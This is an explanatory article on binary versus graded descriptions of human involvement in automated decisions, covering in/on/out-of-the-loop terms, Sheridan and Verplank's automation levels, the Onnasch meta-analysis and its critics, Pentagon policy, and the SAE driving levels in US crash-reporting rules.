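# Graded and binary descriptions of human involvement in AI decisions

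## What human involvement in an automated decision means

Human involvement in automated decision-making is the part people play when software recommends, makes or carries out a decision. Laws, company policies and product descriptions often reduce it to the phrase "human in the loop". Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have described it by degree since the 1970s. The difference between these two kinds of description matters in lending, driving, aviation and medicine, and now also for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages.

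Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application among the decisions that significantly affect a person. The bank could have made its decision in at least four ways.

- A loan officer reads the file, looks at a score from the software, and decides.
- The software drafts the refusal, and nothing goes out until an officer clicks "approve".
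- The software sends refusals by itself after an hour's delay, while an officer watches the queue and can stop any of them.
- The software sends refusals at once. An officer reads a sample at the end of the month and can reopen a case or ask for changes to the software.

The applicant gets the same letter each time.

### In, on and out of the loop

At a stretch, the bank could claim a human in the loop for all four. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* covers people who provide guidance, correct errors or make final decisions, which is broad enough to include the officer with the monthly sample. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asks for "human-in-the-loop oversight" where businesses use Claude for consumer-facing legal, financial or employment purposes. An older version of Anthropic's policy was more exact and required a qualified professional to review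 content before it reached consumers. The officer who approves each letter would meet that requirement, but the one who watches a queue would not.

The phrase "human in the loop" is used loosely, partly because it has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where the human's responses become training data. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls the vocabulary "vexingly ambiguous" and notes that computer scientists apply the same term to an annotator labelling examples for a learning system and to a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation.

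The classic definitions come from the weapons debate. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both without a command, but an operator can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input. Baum and Laux restate the difference between "in" and "on" in causal terms, by asking whether there would be an output if the person did nothing. If not, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If the output takes effect by default but the person can stop or alter it, the person is a switch and is on the loop.

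By that test, the officer who decides and the officer who approves are both in the loop, and the officer watching the queue is on the loop. Monthly review is harder to classify. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, gives it a separate name, "after-the-loop". Baum and Laux treat it as a delayed form of being on the loop, because the reviewer can still change how the system handles later cases. But for the applicant who already has the letter, the reviewer was out of the loop when the decision was made.

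These labels are not very informative until someone specifies which process the loop refers to. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a critique of the US military's use of the term, gives the example of adaptive cruise control. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop; if it is holding speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop. Similarly, if a bank defines the process as "lending", the committee that chose the cut-off score is in the loop for thousands of refusals it never sees. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) add in *Humanwashing* that the phrase implies an even weaker role in everyday English. A colleague who keeps you "in the loop" is informing you and doesn't normally expect you to act, whereas an engineer's control loop carries instructions back to the machine.

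In a binary description, a human either is or is not involved in a decision. People usually use "a human is in the loop" this way, though specialists may draw finer distinctions. A graded description specifies how much, or in which respects, a human is involved. It may use one scale, such as human-factors researchers' ten levels of automation, or several.

### Authority, attention and override ability

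Authority is what the rules permit a person to decide, veto or stop. Attention is how closely the person examines the case or action in front of them. Override ability is whether the person can change or stop the outcome in practice, given their information, time and tools. A person often has some of these without the others, though people tend to assume that they come together.

The operator of the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, has authority but very little practical control. According to a US Army publication, a human operator certifies the target. The robotics writer Peter W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, says the operator has half a second to veto, and few operators are willing to challenge the machine's decisions. Human Rights Watch therefore counts some on-the-loop weapons as effectively out of the loop.

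In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog. Her job was to oversee the car, and she could take over from her seat, but she wasn't paying attention. Investigators also faulted Uber's design, which did too little to keep her attentive.

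Experts can give an automated decision their full attention without having any authority over it. In Britain in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

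Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had authority and were surely paying attention as the aircraft's nose dropped. But they had too little training and information about the automated system pushing the nose down, and they struggled to override it in the emergencies that ended in two fatal crashes. Override ability can also exist alone. For example, a bank clerk's login might be able to reverse any refusal, even though only managers are allowed to do so and nobody asks the clerk to read the files.

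These three features leave out motive. EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions". Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices between 2016 and 2019, did not meet the last condition. Staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the notices, but managers set targets for volume, and many employees processed notices without proper review. Recording the staff's authority and ability to override would not have revealed this problem, though recording their attention might have.

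### Real and nominal oversight

Oversight is real when the person would probably stop or correct a wrong outcome, and nominal when it exists on paper but would rarely change one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same standard, judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They argue that a person can intervene only with both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. Making someone responsible without giving them the agency to intervene creates an illusion of control.

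Oversight is hard to observe because its definition depends on what would happen if the machine were wrong. Suppose two loan officers each approve a thousand of the machine's loan refusals, all of them correct, but one reads every file and the other reads none. The override rate, the share of machine outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects, is zero for both officers. They differ in their catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that a reviewer stops, but nobody can measure that until some outputs are wrong and someone knows which ones. The bank could test the officers by adding a known bad case to the real ones, a method called a seeded test.

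*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on computerised drug prescribing in which correct software alerts cut errors by 58.8 per cent, while incorrect or missing alerts raised them by 86.6 per cent. If the software is usually right, the human and machine together would perform well on average, and that average would hide how little the human adds when the software fails.

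Baum and Laux argue that a person who must approve every decision, but clicks "approve" without judgement, is in the loop but is not an overseer. An attentive person on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, may do more good.

### Why people miss the machine's errors

Automation bias is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", according to a definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*. It produces errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when a person follows bad advice. A loan officer makes the first kind of error by overlooking a mistyped salary that the software accepted, and the second by following a recommendation to refuse an applicant when the credit file clearly shows someone else's name. Expertise does not reliably prevent these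 errors. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds that most definitions of automation-induced complacency share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. Complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable, so people who supervise better software may be less prepared for when it fails. In most offices, other tasks compete for people's attention, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, finds that complacency occurs under those conditions.

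In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had already explained why the problem is so hard to solve. She argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are typically watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

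An operator needs skill to take over from an automated system, and skill fades without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced, yet must take control just when the process is behaving strangely and requires better than average skill. Knowledge of the current situation fades even faster. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time to prepare.

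Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also questioned how operators could judge the decisions of a computer installed because it decides better than they do, and concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task". Her remedies included regular periods of manual work and practice on simulators, and she suspected that the most successful automated systems would need the greatest investment in training.

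The half-hour limit concerns rare signals, whereas a person supervising an AI agent may face too many requests for permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve. They argue that Bainbridge's irony still applies to agents, because people who delegate work lose practice in the skills they need to check it. Part of their evidence is self-report. To the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise. This difference does make agents harder to supervise, but it doesn't prove that people can't learn to do it.

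### The case for each form of description

The best argument for a binary description is that people need to know whether a rule applies. An applicant refused by a bank either has a right to contest an automated decision or doesn't, and the bank needs to know which before it builds the system. Data protection law distinguishes in this way between decisions taken with and without meaningful human involvement. ICO (2026), a draft impact assessment for new guidance on automated decisions, lists regulatory certainty among the benefits of clearer definitions, but also reports that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

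Baum and Laux give a second argument. On the ten-level scale, the computer at level five acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. If an officer goes home early, none of the computer's refusals take effect at level five, but all of them do at level six. This is a difference in kind, and a dividing line shows it better than adjacent numbers, which make it look like a small step.

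A threshold for human involvement gives companies a reason to involve a person just enough to fall on its favourable side. Wilson and colleagues compare this practice to greenwashing and ask what anyone will know about the systems that escape the safeguards because a human took some part. DiNapoli objects that the term "human in the loop" sets no qualitative threshold of involvement, so almost anything can truthfully be described that way.

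A graded description might show what is missing. Suppose the bank had to report that its officer spends four seconds on each refusal, cannot see the applicant's income, and needs a manager's signature to reverse anything. A regulator could still set a threshold for sufficient involvement, and could base it on these facts. But time spent is only a proxy for attention. Four seconds may be plenty for an expert with an obvious case, and officers who know they are being timed can leave files open without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring the overseer is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may game the measures. A single overall grade could also hide the one feature that failed.

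The value of grading human involvement depends on whether it helps outsiders recognise nominal oversight before harm occurs. Where people have worked with automation long enough to leave records, those records can be used to check whether an account of their authority, attention and ability to override the system would have let an outsider do this more reliably than a statement that a human was involved.

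## The human-factors scales of automation and how far experiments support them

Research on automation also began with a binary description. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), experimenters traditionally gave each task either to the human or to the machine. They later turned to the levels in between, hoping that an operator who kept part of the job would stay aware of the situation and cope better if the machine failed. The best-known scale of those levels comes from a report on underwater robots.

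### Ten levels, from choosing to vetoing

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. An operator on the surface may have to work with poor pictures and delayed signals, so it makes sense to leave some of the work to a computer. Sheridan and Verplank's scale ranks levels of automation by how much is left to the computer. The version below paraphrases the wording in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000).

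| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses one and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses one and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Chooses whether to follow it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
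| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Vetoes or lets the action go ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its program calls for it | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

At levels two to four, the computer may list every option or recommend just one, but nothing happens until the person chooses an option and carries it out. At level five, the computer chooses and goes ahead only if the person approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the choice. From level seven on, the person can at best find out what happened and respond.

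The scale combines different dimensions in a single ranking. Levels two to four differ in how many options the person sees, levels five and six in what happens if the person does nothing, and levels seven to nine in what the person learns afterwards. A system that acts only with approval but never reports how the action turned out would be hard to place.

Small changes in a level's wording can change which systems fit it. In the 1978 version of level six, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action, whereas in the 2000 version the person has a restricted time to veto it. The gun operator with half a second to object would fit the 2000 wording but hardly the 1978 wording.

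The levels also describe an arrangement, regardless of how the person acts within it. A loan officer who reads every file before clicking "approve" and one who reads none both work at level five. The scale therefore grades authority but not attention, and it addresses the ability to override mainly through the time allowed at level six.

### Four stages of a task

Sheridan and Verplank's levels mostly concern one part of a task, the choice of what to do. But a machine can influence a decision much earlier, by selecting what the person sees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages, modelled on the steps by which people process information:

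- gathering information, which includes filtering it and drawing attention to parts of it
- analysing the information, for example by combining several readings into one assessment
- choosing an action
- carrying the action out.

Each stage has its own level, from manual to fully automatic, so a system gets a profile of four levels instead of one rank.

In a hypothetical hospital system for patients with infections, monitors track temperature, pulse and blood pressure around the clock and alert a nurse to abnormal values, so information gathering is highly automated. The analysis is also highly automated, because software combines the readings with laboratory results and produces a diagnosis. The choice of action has a low level of automation, because the software lists suitable drugs but the doctor picks one and sets the dose. An infusion pump then delivers the dose by itself, so carrying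 out the action is highly automated.

This hospital can truthfully say that a doctor chooses every treatment, but the doctor bases that choice on readings the software selected and a diagnosis it made. If the software misses an infection, the doctor's authority over the drugs won't help unless the doctor also examines the patient. Another hospital might do the reverse, with a doctor making the diagnosis and software choosing the treatment. The levels of automation at different stages are more or less independent, and "a doctor is involved" describes both hospitals.

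### Why a single number cannot rank every system

Comparing experiments requires a way to tell which of two systems is more automated. One measure is the degree of automation, which combines levels and stages. Linda Onnasch and colleagues used it in a 2014 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier experiments) and set out its rules. Other things being equal, a system counts as more automated if it has a higher level of automation at the same stage, if its automation extends to a later stage, or both.

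The measure is ordinal, which means it ranks systems without specifying the distances between them, just as finishing places in a race don't record how many seconds separated the runners. A ranking is enough to compare some systems but not others.

Suppose a researcher scores each stage 0 for manual, 1 for a low level of automation and 2 for a high level. In ward A, software gathers the data and makes a full diagnosis, and staff do the rest, so the profile is 2, 2, 0, 0. In ward B, software gathers the data, partly analyses it and recommends a drug, so the profile is 2, 1, 1, 0. Both wards are more automated than a third ward at 2, 1, 0, 0, since each scores higher at one stage and the same at the others. But A scores higher than B in analysis and lower in choosing an action.

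Adding up the scores gives each ward 4, but the tie depends on the numbers assigned to the levels. If a high level counts as 5 instead of 2, ward A leads by 10 to 7. If a high level stays at 2 and a low level counts as 1.9, ward B leads by 5.8 to 4. All three scorings keep manual below low and low below high, so an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer any of them. Choosing between them would require showing how much a step from partial to full diagnosis is worth compared with a step from no advice on treatment to some advice. Onnasch and colleagues had no confidence that anyone has done this or can. They could avoid the problem because none of their experiments compared systems like A and B.

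A single number therefore works for comparing two systems only when one is at least as automated as the other at every stage. Otherwise, the comparison depends on the weights its author chose. A hospital regulator might reasonably weight the choice of treatment most heavily, perhaps because mistakes there do the most harm. But that weighting would be a policy about harm, and readers of the score would need to see the weights.

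### What eighteen experiments found

The scales would be more useful if they predicted how people perform. Onnasch and colleagues tested the prediction that more automation improves results while the machine works but makes them worse when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. They found 18 experiments from 1990 onwards, in fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

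Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so a standard meta-analysis would have had to leave many of them out. Onnasch and colleagues instead ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at zero, and separately by outcome. Two conditions shared an outcome rank unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

The researchers then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a correlation for ordered data. Tau is the number of pairs of conditions that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that are in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. It ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose an experiment has three conditions, and people do best with the most automation and equally well with the other two. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is tied, so tau is .82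 after the correction.

Four outcomes matter most here. Routine performance is how well the person and the machine do together while the automation works, measured for instance by how quickly they identify a fault. Manual performance after failure is how well the person does the task alone after the automation fails completely. Workload is the person's rating of the effort, usually on a questionnaire developed by NASA. Situation awareness is how well the person understands what is happening and what will happen next. Some experimenters asked participants about it directly, while others inferred a lack of it from errors such as following wrong advice. The averages across experiments were as follows.

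| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Manual performance after automation failure | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

The benefit of more automation is much better established than the costs. Routine performance improved with more automation in 12 of the 16 experiments and got worse in only one. Manual performance after a failure got worse in five of nine. Workload fell in six experiments but rose steeply in two, and the average just misses the usual significance threshold of .05. Situation awareness fell in five experiments and rose in two, and the average only just meets that threshold.

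All these p-values come from one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. That is defensible, since Onnasch and colleagues had stated their predictions. But two-tailed tests would double the p-values, leaving only the routine benefit below .05.

Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If an experiment has only two conditions, any significant difference between them produces a tau of 1 or −1, whether the automation saved the operator a second or an hour. A tau of −.337 therefore doesn't mean a 34 per cent loss of performance, and it can't be used to work out how many errors a more automated system would cause.

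Onnasch and colleagues also looked for factors that made the trade-off better or worse. The number of tasks participants had to handle at once, their expertise and the design of the display made no apparent difference, though there were too few experiments to rule out an effect of displays. Only the shift from analysing information to choosing actions stood out. In the six experiments where the automation crossed that boundary, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for manual performance after failure.

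Their explanation was that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation, which they need when the machine stops. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever manual recovery is a serious concern. They also doubted the older advice that a medium level of automation is best, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

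If the boundary is real, it matters in banks as well as cockpits, because it would separate software that flags an applicant's income as too low from software that recommends refusing the loan, even though the loan officer makes the final decision in both cases. But the −.90 is weak evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, with taus of −.82 and −1, and Onnasch and colleagues identified the boundary in a follow-up analysis after they had the main results.

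These experiments also measured something different from what oversight requires. When automation breaks down completely, the person has to take over the task, whereas under nominal oversight the machine carries on with a wrong answer and the reviewer approves it. Someone could be good at taking over but bad at noticing wrong answers. Onnasch and colleagues counted failures to notice wrong advice as part of situation awareness, together with questionnaire scores, so their average doesn't measure how often people catch wrong advice.

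### Do the results hold for experts?

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that such results do not carry over to complex workplaces. Over some twenty years of realistic simulator studies, including in nuclear control rooms, they found the standard models of little use for predicting what operators would do. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they list control-room experiments going back to 1997 and call the experience a "road to disillusionment".

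To support their argument, they looked separately at the experiments in the meta-analysis that didn't use student participants. Automation had no significant effect on any outcome for air traffic controllers. Airline pilots did better in routine work with more automation, as predicted, but that was the only outcome available. In one experiment on drones, military personnel did worse in routine work with more automation (a tau of −.82). In another, automation had no significant effect on their routine performance or situation awareness.

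Jamieson and Skraaning also reported their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The experiment compared four levels of automation for the operating procedures. The level had no significant effect on performance or workload. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. This rise was large, with the level of automation accounting for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in awareness not explained by other factors in the experiment.

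They accept that levels may help predict performance in simple settings. They even suspect that the meta-analysis would be a better guide to tasks students can learn in a few hours if it left out the experts. But they object that Onnasch and colleagues did not warn designers of complex systems about this limit.

The complaint is fair, but the expert evidence is also thin. A tau of zero means only that the researchers found no significant difference, and a small experiment can easily miss a real one. These five experiments give reason to doubt that the student results apply to experts, but only the one with air traffic controllers measured manual performance after a failure, which is the half of the lumberjack effect that matters most for safety.

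Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, set out to test the lumberjack effect directly, again with expert operators in a full-scope simulator, and found no trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment did not properly test it. Their objection has some logic, because the effect pairs a gain with a loss, and if extra automation brings operators no gain, it is not clear why it should bring them a loss. Still, an experiment in which a higher degree of automation made no difference in either direction gives the scales little support.

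Other research in complex settings is more favourable to automation, though not conclusive. In a simulation of railway signalling, Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that perceived workload fell as the level of automation rose, in both normal and disrupted conditions. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. They also thought that a middle level could deliver much of the benefit, potentially at lower cost. But the automation still worked in the disrupted conditions, when trains ran late, so these results do not show how signallers would manage without it.

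By 2024 the argument had moved on to what counts as an automation failure. Jamieson and Skraaning used several airline accidents to show how complex such failures are in safety-critical work. In the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the automated system kept acting on a false sensor reading, whereas in the typical experiment the automation stops and a person has to do the task manually.

### Kaber's defence of levels

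The engineer David Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the 1999 paper, has criticised the scales but wants to keep them. His paper on the subject opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, and Jamieson and Skraaning wrote their critique in response to Kaber's paper. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises the special issue.

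According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber concedes that the experiments conflict with one another and that the models are imprecise. But he argues that levels are handy, that human-factors researchers have nothing better to give designers, and that nobody should discard them before a replacement exists. He also cites the SAE levels of driving automation as evidence that practitioners find such scales useful. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, calls for "descriptive accounts of human responses" to different levels, from which researchers could build finer scales. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also thinks the approach is worth saving and proposes simplifications and elaborations of the model to address some of Kaber's concerns.

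Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that finer scales would predict any better. Such scales need large amounts of data on human performance, specific to the conditions of each new design. They quote a researcher who predicted in 1985 that such data would probably never exist, and they believe he was right. They date the idea of levels of automation to the early 1950s, before Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which made it about 65 years old when they wrote. They also argue that the lack of a better theory is no reason to keep using one that the evidence doesn't support.

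Kaber's argument that the scales are convenient supports using them as a vocabulary more than using them to predict how operators will behave. Designers need words for the difference between approving an action and vetoing it. But a prediction is useful only if it is right, and a wrong one could do harm in a nuclear plant or an aircraft.

### Why the Pentagon's advisers rejected levels of autonomy

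Some of the sharpest criticism of levels came from people who wanted more automation. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, advised the Department of Defense to abandon "levels of autonomy". Its task force thought that the armed services were making too little use of proven technology such as automatic take-off and landing, and that talk of levels fed fears of uncontrollable machines.

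The task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels of automation and traced most of them to popular versions of Sheridan's early work. Sheridan had meant his levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment in a mission. Planners turned them into a roadmap, with each level a milestone for engineers to reach. As a result, the services spent time and money adding functions to the computer and neglected how well the computer and its operator worked together.

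The task force thought this produced brittle designs. A drone might fly a planned route well but need extra staff when something unexpected happened, because nobody had designed for that. Engineers who concentrated on the machine also tended to neglect the displays and tools that would show operators whether it was still following the mission's priorities, which left operators with little reason to trust it.

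The Defense Science Board task force also objected that a vehicle can be at more than one level at the same time, so a single rank for the whole vehicle over a whole mission is misleading. For example, a drone can steer itself between waypoints while one person points the camera and another decides where to send it next. The division of labour between people and machine is different for each of these functions, and it may change several times during a flight.

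In place of levels, the task force proposed that designers examine a system from three points of view.

- **Who is using it.** The person operating a vehicle, the leader of a section and the commander of a mission make different kinds of decisions, and a computer could help each of them in different ways.
- **When they are using it.** Planning, take-off, the main part of the mission and landing call for different divisions of work between people and computers.
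- **What the automation might make worse.** The task force listed five trade-offs, including one between optimal performance and resilience. A planning program may find the best route in conditions that its designers foresaw and do badly in others.

The task force presented this as a candidate framework for the department to refine. It would help a programme manager see which jobs the computer does, when it does them and what trade-offs result. It would be less useful to an outsider who wants to know whether an operator has time to stop an attack, because the three views describe a system's design and do not record what its operators do.

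The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, four months after the Board's report. The directive follows the Board's advice in having no numbered levels, but it doesn't use the three views. It sorts weapons into semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous types, which roughly correspond to a human in, on and out of the loop. The 2023 revision kept these distinctions. Both versions require designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither provides a scale for measuring that judgment.

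### Levels as a design guide and as a description

A scale can be a bad guide to design because it doesn't help predict how people will perform, or a bad description because its ranks don't fit the system. Critics of levels often make both complaints together, but the evidence for each is different.

Experience in oil drilling supports the complaint about design. A technical group on automated drilling had discussed Sheridan and Verplank's levels and a later scale by Endsley and Kaber over five or six meetings. At a workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil services company Schlumberger, asked the audience whether anyone found the idea useful. Jamieson and Skraaning report that nobody did. When Jamieson asked for confirmation, Chapman replied that the concept was an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing such systems.

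According to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which Jamieson and Skraaning quote, several airlines had written policies that ranked levels of cockpit automation in a fixed hierarchy. But a pilot can use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, in many combinations. These combinations can't be ranked in a single order, for much the same reason that wards A and B can't. After some experience with the rankings, the airlines dropped them and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

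The airlines' problem was with giving the whole cockpit a single rank. It would still be accurate to record that at a given moment the autopilot was holding the altitude while the pilot controlled the speed by hand. The Defense Science Board's criticism does not rule out such a description either, since Sheridan's levels described an interaction at a particular time before anyone turned them into a roadmap.

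The dispute over experiments does not undermine this narrower use either. The statement "The software sends the refusal unless an officer objects within an hour" is true or false of a bank regardless of the value of Kendall's tau. An applicant can learn from it what will happen if the officer does nothing. But a system's position on Sheridan and Verplank's scale does not show how often the officer would object to a wrong refusal.

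## The SAE driving levels in law and on the road

The best-known scale of automation outside the laboratory is the one for cars, which Kaber cited as evidence that practitioners find levels useful. SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards, first published it in January 2014 as document J3016. SAE took most of the levels from a 2013 study by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute on the legal consequences of automated driving, and added a sixth for cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

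The current text defining the SAE levels is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021), which SAE International wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. The main change in this edition was a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4, according to SAE's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). The edition was still on SAE's website in March 2026, and no later one appears to have replaced it.

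### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

SAE sorts driving systems mainly by who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to what happens, and who takes over when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions its makers designed it for, such as motorways with clear lane markings.

| Level | SAE's name | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Takes over | Where it works |
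|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
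| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could go |

From Level 3 up, the system watches the road instead of the driver. A person using a Level 3 system must still respond to a request to take over and to an obvious fault such as broken suspension. At Level 4, everyone in the car is a passenger.

The person's power to override the system also changes. Up to Level 3, the system has to hand back control as soon as the person asks, but at Levels 4 and 5 it may delay. For instance, a car in a tightly spaced convoy might leave the convoy before handing over control, because a human couldn't safely drive so close to the next vehicle.

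SAE assigns a level to the feature in use, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant and Level 4 valet parking. This avoids giving a whole vehicle a single rank, which the Defense Science Board objected to. SAE also states that the levels are categories and imply no order of merit, and it forbids fractional levels such as 2.5.

### The role and the person in it

In J3016, a driver's "role" is what the designers expect the driver to do. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver, and someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car still counts as the person ready to take over. SAE has a good reason for this rule, because otherwise a car's level would change whenever its driver's attention lapsed. But it also means that the level can't be used to tell whether a driver is paying attention.

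SAE classifies a prototype by the level its engineers intend it to reach, so a system meant for Level 4 counts as Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver has to supervise it. One of Uber's prototypes of this kind killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018. An outsider could have learned nothing from the car's level about the safety driver, who was the last protection against the software's mistakes.

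In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, reported on the Tempe crash. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had also programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for a second while it checked the hazard. The first audible alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver, who could have braked or steered at any time, looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

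The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor oversight of its drivers as a contributing factor. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera in the cabin filmed the driver, so Uber could have checked how attentive she was on earlier trips, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage.

### How the levels entered the law

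NHTSA, the US road safety agency, uses SAE's levels in all its publications and regulatory actions, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The levels have a direct legal effect in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which has governed crash reporting since June 2025. The companies named in the order must report certain crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began, and what they must report depends on the level of automation.

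| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
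| Less damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

The order takes its definitions from the April 2021 edition of J3016, so a new edition would not change anyone's duties until NHTSA amended the order. Levels 0 and 1 carry no reporting duty. For reporting, the order therefore sorts the six levels into three groups. Companies don't have to state the exact level in a routine report, though NHTSA can ask for it when it investigates.

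In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) records that one commenter wanted to remove Level 2 from the order. The agency refused because Level 2 reports had already informed numerous investigations. It said the duties are heavier at Levels 3 to 5 because those systems have more control over the driving. It plans to turn the order into permanent regulations.

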